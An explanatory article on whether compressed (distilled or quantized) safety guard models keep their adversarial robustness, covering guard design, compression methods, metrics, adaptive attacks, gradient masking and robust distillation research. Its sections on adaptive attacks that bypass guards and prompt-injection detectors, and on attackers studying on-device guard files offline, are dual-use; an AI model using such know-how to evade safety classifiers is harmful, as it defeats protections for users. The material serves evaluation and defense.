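# Does Distilling or Quantizing a Guard Model Preserve Its Adversarial Robustness?

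## Guard models, compression and adversarial robustness

A guard model is a classifier that runs alongside a chat model and labels its inputs or outputs as safe or unsafe. Many guards are language models with billions of parameters, too slow for some uses and too large for a phone, so developers often ship a compressed copy. They either train a smaller model to reproduce the original's outputs (distillation) or store the original's parameters in fewer bits (quantization).

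Adversarial robustness is how well a model keeps giving the right output on inputs chosen to make it fail. A compressed model can score close to the original on ordinary test data and still be less robust. Few published experiments attack compressed guard models directly. Much of the relevant evidence comes from chat models or image classifiers and applies only partly to guards.

### What a guard takes in and puts out

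In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) at Meta fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter language model as a classifier, setting a pattern that many open guards still follow. The model's input contains a list of forbidden categories with descriptions, an instruction to judge either the user's message or the reply, the conversation, and the answer format. Its output starts with "safe" or "unsafe", and "unsafe" is followed by a list of the violated categories. Because that first word is a single token (the unit of text a language model produces), the probability of "unsafe" can serve as a score. A developer picks a threshold, often 0.5, and the system blocks whatever scores above it.

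A guard can check the chat model's input, its output, or both. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) distinguishes prompt moderation, which classifies a request as safe or unsafe, from response moderation, which classifies a reply given the request. The request matters because a reply such as "yes, about two spoonfuls" could answer a question about cake or about poison. The system typically withholds flagged text and shows a stock refusal.

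Developers train an aligned model (a chat model trained to refuse harmful requests) to refuse using the same weights that generate its answers, with methods such as reinforcement learning from human feedback. There is usually no separate label to log or threshold to adjust. A guard model, by contrast, can have different weights and even a different architecture from the chat model, so a developer can replace either one without changing the other.

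Compression therefore harms guards and aligned chat models differently. Quantizing a guard's weights can push a harmful prompt's score across the threshold, which lets the prompt through. An aligned model may answer a prompt it would have refused before quantization, but the answer can also get worse, sometimes to the point of gibberish. Results about refusal in quantized chat models are a reason to test guards, but they are a poor basis for predicting how much robustness a guard will lose.

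### Why developers compress guards

On a phone, the hard limit is memory. A model with 8 billion parameters at 16 bits each needs about 16 gigabytes for its weights alone. Lee, Seong and colleagues (2024) note in *HarmAug* that phones such as the iPhone 15 and the Pixel 8 Pro have 6 to 12 gigabytes, of which an app usually gets a small portion. They say a 7-billion-parameter model does not fit even at 8 bits. In *Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4*, Fedorov, Plawiak and colleagues at Meta (2024) shrank a guard model to 440 megabytes by combining quantization and distillation with pruning, which removes parts of the network.

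Delay matters too, because the guard may run on every message. Da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026) report that open guards with 1 to 9 billion parameters take seconds per request on an ordinary processor (*A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*). They distilled such a guard into several small models, one of which answers in about 24 milliseconds.

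A guard's speed depends on how much text it outputs as well as on its size. In *GLiGuard*, Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues (2026) timed several guards on a data-centre graphics processor. With a short input, the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard took 426 milliseconds and the 4-billion version took 421, so halving the model saved only 5 milliseconds. ShieldGemma, with 27 billion parameters, took 85 milliseconds because it outputs a single word, whereas Qwen3Guard writes structured text. Their own guard, which has 0.3 billion parameters and was designed to be small rather than compressed from a larger model, took 26 milliseconds.

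Privacy gives developers another reason to run guards locally. In *MobileGrail*, Zhang, Li and Chen (2026) study guards for agents that operate phone apps. They point out that a guard in the cloud exposes every screen to a remote server, including payments and medical records. Small guards can also be useful on servers. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) pairs a 0.8-billion-parameter model, meant to screen every request, with a 4-billion-parameter model that can recheck uncertain cases.

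### Distillation

Distillation trains a small model, the student, to match the outputs of a larger one, the teacher. Its usual form comes from *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015), in which the student learns from the teacher's full probability distribution as well as the correct answers. The distribution carries more information than the label alone because it can show, for example, that an image of a 2 looks slightly like a 3. In the paper's test on handwritten digits, a small network made 146 errors after ordinary training and 74 when also trained to match a larger network's outputs. The larger network made 67.

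For a guard, Lee and colleagues use a loss (the quantity that training drives down) with two terms, averaged over the training examples:

loss = (1 − λ) · KL(p ‖ q) + λ · CE(c, q)

Here p is the teacher's probability that the text is harmful, q is the student's, and c is the label in the dataset, 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless.

- **KL(p ‖ q)** is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, p · log(p/q) + (1 − p) · log((1 − p)/(1 − q)). It is zero when student and teacher give the same probability and grows as they move apart.
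- **CE(c, q)** is the cross-entropy on the label, −[c · log q + (1 − c) · log(1 − q)]. It is small when the student puts a high probability on the correct label. (The published equation drops the minus sign.)
- **λ** is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the balance. Lee and colleagues used 0.5.

Suppose the teacher assigns a harmful prompt a 0.9 probability of being harmful, and the student assigns it 0.6. With natural logarithms, the divergence is 0.23 and the cross-entropy is 0.51, so the loss at λ = 0.5 is 0.37. Training then adjusts the student's weights to raise its probability, q.

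Many versions also soften the teacher's outputs by dividing its raw scores by a temperature T before converting them to probabilities. A higher T gives a flatter spread. The gradients of the teacher-matching term shrink as 1/T², so Hinton and colleagues multiplied that term by T² to keep the balance between the loss terms steady. Whether softening helps a guard is less clear, because the teacher's spread over two labels is a single number, with much less detail than a spread over ten digits. Lee and colleagues tried several temperatures and got their best results with hard labels, which give only the teacher's verdict.

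Both terms in this loss are averages over a training set, and neither accounts for an attacker, so a student can match its teacher closely on that set and still differ from it on prompts unlike those in the set. Lee and colleagues attribute the weakness of plainly distilled guards to the narrow range of harmful instructions in existing data, and they had a language model generate 100,000 more. The added data widens the range of prompts on which student and teacher agree, but it doesn't show where that range ends. The student also often has a different architecture from its teacher, with its own weaknesses.

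In one of their digit experiments, Hinton and colleagues removed every 3 from the student's training data. The student made only 206 errors in total, but 133 of them were on 3s. Raising a single bias term, which made the student more likely to answer "3" for any image, brought its accuracy on 3s to 98.6%. The student had learned what a 3 looks like, but its threshold was wrong. A guard that inherits its teacher's threshold could fail in the same way.

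### Quantization

Quantization usually leaves the architecture alone and rounds the weights. In the 4-bit scheme of Fedorov and colleagues, the weights fall into groups that share a scale, equal to the largest absolute weight in the group divided by 7.5. The software divides each weight by the scale, rounds to the nearest integer and clips the result to the range from −8 to 7, which has sixteen values and so fits in 4 bits. Multiplying by the scale recovers an approximate weight. For a group of four weights with a scale of 0.75 / 7.5 = 0.1:

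| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weight | 0.75 | −0.31 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Divided by the scale | 7.5 | −3.1 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Stored integer | 7 | −3 | 1 | 0 |
| Decoded weight | 0.7 | −0.3 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Error | −0.05 | +0.01 | −0.02 | −0.04 |

The first value rounds to 8, which is out of range, so it is clipped to 7. The last weight rounds to 0. If the first weight had been 7.5, the scale would have been 1 and the other three weights would have become 0. Large groups are risky because one outlier coarsens the grid for every weight in the group. Fedorov and colleagues used groups of 256 weights for most of the network. Smaller groups preserve the weights more accurately but take more space, since a 16-bit scale for every 32 weights adds half a bit per weight.

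The effect of the rounding errors depends on the input. A layer of a network multiplies inputs by weights and adds up the products. For the inputs 1, 1, 1, −1, the original weights above give 0.52 and the decoded ones give 0.50. For 1, −1, 1, 1, they give 1.22 and 1.10. The same rounding produces an error six times as large because the four errors all have the same sign once multiplied by these inputs. On most inputs the errors partly cancel, but an attacker can search for inputs where they don't. This toy example shows only that the worst-case error can be well above the average error, not how large the gap is in a real network with billions of weights and many layers.

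Developers can round a finished model's weights without further training (post-training quantization) or simulate the rounding during training so that the weights adapt to it (quantization-aware training). Fedorov and colleagues used quantization-aware training for most of their guard. Lin, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *AWQ*, explain that people usually choose post-training quantization for large language models because the extra training takes a lot of compute. They also explain that using fewer bits speeds up text generation on a device because moving weights out of memory takes longer than the arithmetic.

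The names on download pages mix file types, rounding methods and bit widths:

- **GGUF** is a file format that holds weights, often quantized, together with metadata. The program llama.cpp uses it to run models on ordinary computers.
- **AWQ** is a rounding method that scales up the roughly 1% of weight channels that matter most, found by looking at the activations (the numbers flowing through the network).
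- **GPTQ**, from Frantar, Ashkboos and Hoefler (2022), in *GPTQ*, is a one-shot rounding method that uses approximate second-order information to compensate for errors, down to 3 or 4 bits per weight.
- **W4A16** means 4-bit weights and 16-bit activations.
- **W8A8** means 8 bits for both weights and activations, as integers or as floating-point numbers.

The label "4-bit" doesn't identify a specific model. Kurt (2026), in *Which Quantization Should I Use?*, compares four 4-bit GGUF schemes for one chat model. Kurtić, Marques and colleagues (2024), in *"Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death"?*, made W4A16 versions of the chat model Llama-3.1-8B with both GPTQ and AWQ. On a coding test, the original scored 67.3, the GPTQ version 67.1 and the AWQ version 63.0. A test result therefore applies only to the build tested, meaning one compressed file made by one method with one set of settings. Those settings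 include the sample text that AWQ and GPTQ use to tune the rounding. Lin and colleagues took their sample text from pre-training data, which is sensible for a general model but isn't aimed at preserving behaviour on attack prompts.

### The metrics

Most studies of guards report some of these numbers:

- **Recall** is the share of harmful items that the guard flags.
- **False positive rate** is the share of harmless items that it wrongly flags.
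- **F1** combines recall with precision, the share of flagged items that really are harmful. It is their harmonic mean, 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall).
- **AUPRC** is the area under the curve of precision against recall as the threshold moves through all its values. It measures how well the scores rank harmful items above harmless ones.
- **Attack success rate** is the share of attack attempts that work.

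F1 depends heavily on the mix of the test set. A guard with a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 5% has an F1 of 0.92 on a set that is half harmful. If only one item in a hundred is harmful, which may be closer to real traffic, the same guard's F1 is 0.26, because false alarms far outnumber correct detections. AUPRC isn't tied to a particular threshold, so a copy can keep its AUPRC while missing more harmful items at the threshold the developer ships. A test set with only harmful items can't measure false alarms. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues found that all their public benchmarks contained only harmful items and set aside 600 harmless prompts, many of which looked harmful on the surface.

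Attack success rate needs the most care because studies define it differently. For a guard tested on its own, the rate is 100% minus the recall on attack prompts. Some studies count a success only when the prompt passes the guard and the chat model then does what the attacker wanted, so their figures will be lower for the same guard.

### Ordinary data, static attacks and adaptive attacks

The question of whether a compressed guard model works as well as the original has at least three meanings, and a yes in one sense is weak evidence for a yes in the next.

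Preserving a model's performance can mean that the compressed copy scores the same as the original on ordinary data. Quantized chat models often come close. Kurtić and colleagues tested Llama-3.1 models from 8 to 405 billion parameters on standard academic benchmarks, none of which involves an adversary, and found that the quantized versions kept about 99% of the original score.

Preserving robustness can mean that the copy does as well as the original on a static attack set, a fixed list of attack prompts written without reference to the model under test. Such lists are easy to run and repeat, and they catch a copy that no longer detects familiar attacks. But real attackers keep trying after a known attack fails, which a fixed list doesn't test.

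Preserving robustness can also mean that the copy resists an adaptive attack as well as the original does. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines an adaptive attack as one constructed after the defense is fully specified, using knowledge of that defense. It adds that if the defense changes, the attack has to take the new version into account. Compression changes the defense, so prompts optimized against the original are just another static test set when used on the copy.

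Earlier work gives good reason to insist on adaptive attacks. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen published defenses, even though the original papers had already attempted adaptive tests. No single strategy would have worked against all thirteen. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) bypassed twelve language model defenses, with success rates above 90% for most. The original papers had mostly reported rates near zero.

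Four of the twelve were stand-alone detectors, the most similar to guard models in that study. They look for prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that a model processes for its user. An automated search that received the detector's score after each attempt succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of them and 71% of the time against the fourth.

The numbers below are invented to show how a copy can pass the first test and fail the last. Each row is a set of 1,000 prompts, and each cell is the number of prompts the guard flags.

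| Prompts | Original | Copy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary harmless prompts (false alarms) | 50 | 51 |
| Ordinary harmful prompts | 910 | 908 |
| Static attack set | 840 | 815 |
| Attack prompts fitted to the original | 550 | 690 |
| Attack prompts fitted to the copy | 780 | 240 |

The original and the copy perform almost identically on ordinary data, and the copy loses 2.5 points on the static set, which a developer might well accept. The fair comparison tests each model against the attack fitted to it, and there recall drops from 55% for the original to 24% for the copy. The copy does better in the fourth row only because those prompts were tuned to the original's weaknesses and missed the copy's, so the result doesn't show that the copy is more robust.

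This pattern is unsurprising because ordinary prompts mostly score far from the threshold, where small changes to the model don't affect the verdict, while an adaptive search targets prompts whose scores have fallen in the copy. Only measurement can show whether real copies lose anything like 31 points, and the gap could be small. In *Jagged Robustness*, Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026) tested the chat model Qwen3-4B with an attack fitted to its 4-bit copy. The attack widened the copy's gap in harmful compliance over the original from 8.2 to 13.6 points. They call the effect modest, and it came mostly from the original refusing more.

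The absolute level of robustness matters as much as the gap between the original and its copy. If the original already fails against nine in ten adaptive attacks, compression can reduce its robustness only a little further, so a finding of "no measurable loss of robustness" would be true but useless. The attacks on the two models also have to be equally strong, with the same number of tries and the same access. Nasr and colleagues distinguish between attackers who have the full model, those who see only its scores, and those who see only its final output. Moving a guard from a server to a phone can shift an attacker from the last group to the first, because anyone who extracts the file can study that exact build offline for as long as they like.

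## Theory and image-classifier experiments on passing robustness from teacher to student

Much of the research on distillation and robustness uses image classifiers. An attacker changes each pixel by a small amount, often too little for a person to notice, to make the classifier mislabel the image. The altered image is called an adversarial example. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier still labels correctly under attack, and clean accuracy is its accuracy on unaltered images.

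### Defensive distillation and masked gradients

Researchers initially hoped that distillation itself would make a classifier robust. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, proposed defensive distillation, in which the student is the same size as the teacher. They divided the teacher's raw scores (its logits) by a high temperature during training, trained the student on the teacher's outputs at the same temperature, and then ran the student at a temperature of 1. An attack's success rate fell from 95.89% to 0.45% on a network for handwritten digits, and from 87.89% to 5.11% on one for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes.

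Attacks of this kind use the network's gradient with respect to the pixels to find the changes that will shift the output fastest. Papernot and colleagues found that distillation could shrink these gradients by a factor of 10^30, and took this as a sign that the network had become less sensitive to input changes.

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, found a more mundane explanation for why attacks failed on distilled networks. Training at a temperature of 100 divides the student's logits by 100, so the student learns to produce logits about 100 times larger than usual. When the temperature is set back to 1, the logits stay large but are no longer divided, which pushes the probabilities extremely close to 0 or 1. In a two-class network, for example, a gap of 5 between the logits gives the wrong class a probability of 0.7%, while a gap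 of 500 gives it about 10^−217, which a computer using 32-bit numbers stores as zero. The gradient of the loss shrinks with that probability and also becomes zero, so an attack that follows the gradient fails even though adversarial examples still exist.

Dividing the logits by 100 before computing the gradient restores a usable gradient without changing any of the network's labels. With this fix and two other small changes, the attack succeeded on 96.4% of the digits, compared with 86% against a network without distillation, and altered 4.7% of the pixels on average. In a follow-up, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), the two researchers built stronger attacks that succeeded every time against defensively distilled networks. On the digits, one of these attacks had to change the image slightly more than for an ordinary network (an average Euclidean distance of 2.2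 instead of 1.76), a very small gain in robustness compared with the original claim.

A defense masks its gradients when they don't point usefully towards the nearest adversarial examples. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) calls this one of the most common reasons a defense looks effective and later breaks. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* examined nine defenses from a leading machine learning conference in 2018 and found a form of gradient masking in seven.

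### Masked gradients in quantized networks

Quantization can mask gradients too. Galloway, Taylor and Moussa (2017), in *Attacking Binarized Neural Networks*, studied networks whose weights and activations are all +1 or −1. They suggested that such low precision could improve robustness against some attacks, but also noticed that some of these networks behaved like defensively distilled ones.

Gupta and Ajanthan (2020), in *Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks*, showed that quantization can make a network look much more robust than it is. Under a standard gradient attack on CIFAR-10, a full-precision network had a robust accuracy of 0%, while a version with one-bit weights had 26.98%. With 20 random restarts of the attack, the one-bit network's robust accuracy was still 17.91%. They then multiplied its logits by a single positive number, chosen to make the gradients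 informative again. This scaling can't change which class scores highest, but it let the attack reduce robust accuracy to 0%.

Rounding the activations seems to disrupt gradient estimation more than rounding the weights does. Bernhard, Moellic and Dutertre (2019), in *Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks*, compared networks with 1 to 4 bits. One of their attacks, which estimates the gradient by making tiny changes to the input and watching the output, reduced CIFAR-10 accuracy to 0% for the full-precision network and for every network with only its weights rounded. When the activations were rounded as well, accuracy stayed between 56% and 83%. A tiny change to the input often leaves a rounded activation unchanged, which makes the estimated gradient zero, or moves it to the next rounded value, which makes the estimate huge. Another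 attack, which uses an approximate gradient for the rounding step, reduced the accuracy of those same networks to 11% at most.

*Defensive Quantization* (2019) reports that a network with 2-bit activations scored 71.03% against an attacker who could see its weights and 61.57% against one who couldn't. A higher score against the better-informed attacker is a warning sign. Extra knowledge should never make an attacker weaker, so the 71.03% can't be a fair measure of robustness.

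For guards, the risk of gradient masking probably depends on the type of quantization. The common W4A16 builds round only the weights, with a scale for each group. Gupta and Ajanthan saw no masking in larger one-bit image networks that used extra scales and kept the first and last layers at full precision. W8A8 builds also round activations, but much more finely than the networks above. None of these experiments used a language model, so a tester whose gradient attack fails on a quantized guard should still check whether the guard is robust or the attack was ineffective. Testing it only with prompts that fool the original guard isn't enough, because Bernhard and colleagues found that adversarial examples transferred poorly between full-precision and quantized networks.

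### Adversarially Robust Distillation

Defensive distillation was meant to create robustness, while later methods were meant to transfer it from an already robust teacher to a smaller student. The teacher usually gets its robustness from adversarial training, in which each step attacks the network and then trains it on the attacked images.

Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Distillation*, put the attack inside the distillation loss. Their method, ARD, minimizes the average of

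loss = α · T² · KL(student(x + δ), teacher(x)) + (1 − α) · CE(student(x), y)

Here x is an image, y its label and T the temperature. δ is the change to the image, within a fixed limit per pixel, that most increases the student's error. At each step, the training program searches for δ, then updates the student to bring its output on the attacked image closer to the teacher's output on the clean one. The teacher never processes an attacked image. The weight α balances imitating the teacher against fitting the labels. Goldblum and colleagues mostly set it to 1, which drops the labels from the loss.

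They also tried ordinary distillation on clean images. The table shows the robust accuracy of small MobileNetV2 students on CIFAR-10 when the attacker can change each pixel by up to 8 of its 255 brightness levels.

| Teacher | Teacher | Student, clean images only | Student, ARD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ordinary training | 0% | 0% | 44.61% |
| ResNet-18, adversarial training | 44.46% | 38.21% | 50.22% |
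| WideResNet, robust training (TRADES) | 56.61% | 21.69% | 50.42% |

Surprisingly, the student in the second row, trained only on clean images, kept most of its teacher's robustness. Adding random crops and flips raised a clean-image student's robust accuracy from 32.05% to 38.21%, which Goldblum and colleagues attribute to the student learning the teacher's behaviour at more points. But the effect is fragile. A WideResNet teacher with ordinary adversarial training was about as robust as the ResNet-18 (45.75%), yet its clean-image student reached only 5.46%.

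The ARD students beat one of their teachers, but that comparison slightly overstates the benefit of the method. The same small network reached 46.90% with adversarial training and no teacher, so the robust teachers added between 3 and 4 points. Even a teacher with no robustness produced an ARD student at 44.61%. Most of the student's robustness therefore seems to come from the attacks in the training loop. Those attacks make training much slower. ARD took 41 hours on one graphics processor, compared with 5 hours for distillation on clean images.

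### Input-gradient alignment

Shao, Yi and colleagues (2021) reported in *How and When Adversarial Robustness Transfers in Knowledge Distillation?* that standard distillation fails to preserve robustness. They distilled a WideResNet with 56.68% robust accuracy into MobileNetV2, and the student's robust accuracy was 5.97%.

A student can match its teacher on every training image without inheriting the teacher's robustness. Suppose, as a made-up example, that the teacher's logit for the correct class is 2 higher than its logit for the other class, and that each unit of change an attacker makes to the image shrinks this lead by 1. The label flips after 2 units. If the student's lead is also 2 but shrinks by 10 per unit, its label flips after 0.2 units. Both networks give the correct class a probability of 88% on the original image, so the distillation loss is zero. The loss does not measure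 how quickly the outputs change when the image is altered.

Shao and colleagues therefore added a term for the slopes. Their method, knowledge distillation with input gradient alignment (KDIGA), uses the usual label and teacher terms plus

λ · ‖∇ₓ CE(student(x), y) − ∇ₓ CE(teacher(x), y)‖

Another method trains the student to reduce the distance between its loss gradients with respect to the pixels and the teacher's. Computing this distance takes much less computation than searching for an attack at every step. On CIFAR-10, the method raised the student's robust accuracy from 5.97% to 17.81%, close to the 20.73% achieved with ARD, and combining the two methods gave up to 27.50%. On ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, a student's robust accuracy under a small perturbation rose from 1.5% to 37.5%, compared with 59.4% for the teacher.

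They also proved that, under two assumptions, the KDIGA student is at least as robust as its teacher.

- The student is perfect, meaning that its training loss is exactly zero on every example. Its outputs and gradients then match the teacher's.
- Both networks are linear around each example, out to the distance at which the teacher's robustness is guaranteed.

The proof uses the fact that two linear functions with the same value and slope at a point agree everywhere in the region. Any change to the input within that region that preserves the teacher's label therefore preserves the student's too. Without the gradient term, the student only has to match the teacher at the point itself, and its outputs nearby are unconstrained.

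Real networks satisfy neither assumption exactly. The proof also assumes both zero loss and less than full certainty, which conflict, because a loss of exactly zero requires the student to be completely certain of the correct label. It needs the second assumption because a completely certain network has a loss gradient of zero whatever its slope, so matching gradients would reveal nothing about that slope.

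The theorem is better read as a reason to try the method than as a guarantee for any student. Shao and colleagues also derived a looser bound without those assumptions. It limits the gap between the student's and teacher's losses under attack to the sum of their losses on clean data, their departures from linearity, and the size of the attack times the distance between their gradients. The measured gradient distances are consistent with this bound. The distance was 1.958 after standard distillation, 0.587 after KDIGA, and 0.569 after ARD, which has no gradient term.

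Measured robustness also depended on the attack. A vision transformer (a different type of image network) trained with KDIGA had a robust accuracy of 50.4% under a standard gradient attack but 32.6% under AutoAttack, a stronger collection of attacks, with the same limit on pixel changes.

### Why the two experiments disagree

Goldblum and colleagues reported that a student can inherit robustness from clean images, and Shao and colleagues reported that it can't. They used different teachers, and they gave the labels different weights. Shao and colleagues weighted the labels and the teacher's outputs equally, at 0.5 each, whereas the 38.21% student had trained on the teacher's outputs alone. An appendix to the ARD paper shows how much this matters for that student and its ResNet-18 teacher:

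| Weight on the labels (1 − α) | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 38.21% | 76.86% |
| 1% | 28.36% | 82.93% |
| 5% | 9.65% | 91.58% |
| 10% | 7.96% | 92.34% |
| 50% | 2.73% | 92.14% |

Giving the labels a weight of 1% lowered the student's robust accuracy by almost ten points. With equal weights, the student did even worse than the 5.97% student, so the two papers mostly agree when their settings match. Shao and colleagues knew that ARD was more robust without the labels, but kept them because removing them greatly reduced clean accuracy.

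A likely reason is that training on the labels reinforces any pattern that predicts the class, including fragile patterns that a robust teacher learned to ignore. The robust ResNet-18 teacher has a clean accuracy of only 76.54%, so a student that reaches 92% must be using patterns its teacher doesn't.

The choice of teacher also matters. The student with 5.46% accuracy under attack was distilled from a WideResNet without any labels in the loss, yet the student's clean accuracy was 92.49%, eight points above the teacher's. Perhaps this large teacher was so confident on its training images that its outputs were nearly identical to the labels. Goldblum and colleagues didn't test this, but later research suggests the same explanation.

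### When a more robust teacher gives a worse student

A more robust teacher gives a more robust student, but only up to a point. *Revisiting Adversarial Robustness Distillation* (2021) found that a moderately large teacher can be better than a very large one, and called this effect robust saturation. The usual explanation was that the student is too small to imitate such a large network.

Lee and Chung (2025), in *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation*, showed that capacity alone can't explain how much robustness a student gains from its teacher. They used a successor to ARD to distill several robust WideResNets into the same ResNet-18 student on CIFAR-10. The two numbers in each WideResNet's name give its depth and width, and robust accuracy is measured under AutoAttack.

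| Teacher | Teacher's robust accuracy | Student's robust accuracy | Transferable share |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 44.07% | 19.9% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 64.20% | 50.94% | 67.7% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 63.38% | 41.08% | 14.9% |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 56.94% | 52.21% | 98.1% |

The least robust teacher produced the best student, and the smallest teacher (28-10) produced the worst. A ResNet-18 trained to be robust without a teacher reached 46.46%, higher than the students of two of these four teachers.

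The last column contains their explanation. For each training image, they computed the change δ_S that best attacks the student and the change δ_T that best attacks the teacher. They call the example transferable if

KL(teacher(x + δ_S) ‖ teacher(x)) ≥ KL(teacher(x + δ_S) ‖ teacher(x + δ_T))

In other words, the student's attack moves the teacher's output at least as close to its output under the teacher's own worst attack as to its original output. The teacher can still give the right label. When the attack has no effect on the teacher, the teacher remains very confident about an image the student is getting wrong. The student then learns to classify its attacked training images correctly in ways that don't generalize. The student's robust accuracy on test images fell 5 to 7 points from its peak during training with the two harmful teachers, and at most 0.2 points with the two good ones.

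A correlation over a handful of teachers could have many causes, but Lee and Chung also changed one teacher directly. As they mixed more of the true labels into its outputs, the teacher became more confident and the student became less stable from one training set to another. True labels also ruined the clean-image students above.

Their remedy, SAAD, weights each training example by the entropy (a measure of uncertainty) of the teacher's output on the attacked image, so examples on which the teacher stays very confident count for little. With the 73.71% teacher, SAAD produced a student with 50.34% robust accuracy, against 44.94% for the best earlier method. With a good teacher, it made almost no difference (52.69% against 52.55%). Choosing a suitable teacher therefore helped more than fixing the loss for an unsuitable one. Leaving transferable examples out of training lowered the student's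 robust accuracy by only 1.4 points, so other examples are useful too.

Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, then looked for the cause. They trained 60 robust models of each architecture, using different methods and random seeds, and counted the CIFAR-10 training images that all 60 got wrong under attack. Out of 50,000 images, the count was 8,979 for MobileNetV2, 5,217 for ResNet-18 and 1,559 for WideResNet-34-10. They call these images robustly unlearnable for that architecture. A larger network can learn many of the images that a smaller one can't, so the images aren't simply corrupt.

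They formalize this observation in a model simple enough for proofs. Each input has several patches, one containing a signal and the rest random noise. In most examples, the signal is a feature that the student, a two-layer network, can learn. In a few, it is a second feature that the student's weights can't respond to. Both teachers in the model are robust, and both are confident about the learnable examples. The "good" teacher gives even odds on the unlearnable ones, while the "bad" teacher can use the second feature and is confident about those too.

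For an example with two possible labels, the gradient of the distillation loss with respect to the student's score z is σ(z) − p, where σ(z) is the student's probability for the correct label and p is the teacher's. Since the student can't detect the signal in an unlearnable example, its score starts near 0 and its probability near 0.5. If the good teacher also gives 0.5, the gradient is about zero and the student barely changes. If the bad teacher gives 0.99, the gradient is −0.49, so training keeps raising the score, which the student can only achieve by memorizing the random noise in that example.

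According to the theorem, the student learns the useful feature with high probability under either teacher. Its robust test error goes to zero under the good teacher but stays at about one half or more under the bad one, which is no better than guessing between two labels. The memorized noise gives an attacker a direction in which to push new inputs, strongly enough to outweigh the useful feature. Ordinary adversarial training on hard labels fails in the same way once the data contains a few unlearnable examples.

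These results hold when the inputs are high-dimensional (the dimension has to grow roughly with the square of the number of examples), very few examples are unlearnable, and, for the good teacher, training time stays below an upper limit. They also assume that the student can't use the second feature, which doesn't follow from the student's size. The training attacks change only the signal patch, while the attacker at test time can change the whole input, so the student is never trained against the attack that defeats it. Lee and Chung see this restriction as an idealization that makes the student's failure more significant, but it also leaves open whether broader training attacks would prevent the memorization.

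Experiments on real images give the theory some support. Across five distillation methods, students averaged 40.68% robust accuracy when the teacher was very confident on the unlearnable images (entropy 0.059) and 50.59% when it was unsure (entropy 1.882, out of a possible 2.3). In a wider set of public models, the teacher's uncertainty on these images predicted the student's robustness well, while the teacher's own robust accuracy was negatively correlated with the student's. Both papers come from the same two researchers and concern small images, so independent tests on other kinds of data would be valuable.

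### What carries over to text guards

The most obvious difference between image classifiers and guards is how they are attacked. Pixel values can change by tiny amounts, and a limit of 8 brightness levels defines a small region around each image that a training program can search. Text has no such region, because a prompt changes by whole tokens and an attacker can rewrite all of it, translate it or wrap it in a story without changing the request. A developer could compute the KDIGA term using a guard's gradients with respect to the vectors that represent its tokens, but most points between those vectors correspond to no text. Two guards with the same output and gradient at one prompt may disagree completely about a paraphrase of it. The KDIGA theorem therefore doesn't cover rewording, and ARD would need to search over rewritten prompts instead of over δ.

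The image and guard teachers also differ. The robust image classifiers above withstood attacks on roughly half to three quarters of test images, after being trained specifically to resist those attacks. A guard used as a teacher may have had no such training, and most of the stand-alone detectors that Nasr and colleagues attacked failed more than 90% of the time. When an image teacher had no robustness, ordinary distillation produced a student with none. If text behaves similarly, a distilled guard may often preserve its teacher's robustness and still have very little.

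The ARD result with a non-robust teacher is more encouraging, because it suggests that a student can become more robust than its teacher if its own training includes attacks. *HarmAug* adds varied harmful prompts, which is closer to adding crops and flips than to training on attacks. The student learns from the teacher's verdicts on more prompts, but the method doesn't search for prompts on which the student fails.

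The findings about confidence don't depend on pixels, so they are the most likely to carry over to guard models. *HarmAug* gives the labels and the teacher's outputs equal weight, and image students trained with that weighting inherited almost no robustness. A large guard may also recognize a disguised request that a small student can't. If the teacher labels it "unsafe" with 99% confidence, the student might learn to rely on an accidental feature of the wording, which an attacker could then remove or imitate. This is a prediction from image experiments and a two-layer model. A developer could test it by comparing students of the same size whose teachers differ in confidence on the prompts that small guards get wrong.

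## Benchmark scores of guards before and after quantization

Several developers have published scores for a guard before and after quantization. Nearly all of these comparisons use ordinary test data rather than prompts designed to fool the quantized version in particular. They can show whether the quantized guard still works on ordinary inputs. It mostly does, with small average losses but much larger ones for some languages and kinds of content.

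### Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4

Fedorov and colleagues started from Llama Guard 3-1B, a guard with about a billion parameters, and made four changes to it.

They pruned the network from 16 layers to 12 and quantized its weights to 4 bits, using quantization-aware training. They rounded the embedding layer, which turns each token into a vector, without this training because rounding barely changed the model's accuracy.

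The build also rounds the inputs to each linear layer to 8 bits. The software sets the rounding scale separately for each token, using the smallest and largest values that token produces. The input text, which an attacker may have written, therefore affects how coarse the rounding is. Whether this matters in practice is an open question.

The third change was to the output layer. A language model normally scores every token in its vocabulary, about 128,000 for Llama 3 models, but a guard needs only the tokens that spell "safe", "unsafe" and the category codes. Fedorov and colleagues kept 20. This step alone should be almost harmless, because the raw scores of "safe" and "unsafe" stay the same. If the full layer gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.59, "safe" 0.40 and everything else 0.01, the shortened layer gives "unsafe" 0.596 and "safe" 0.404.

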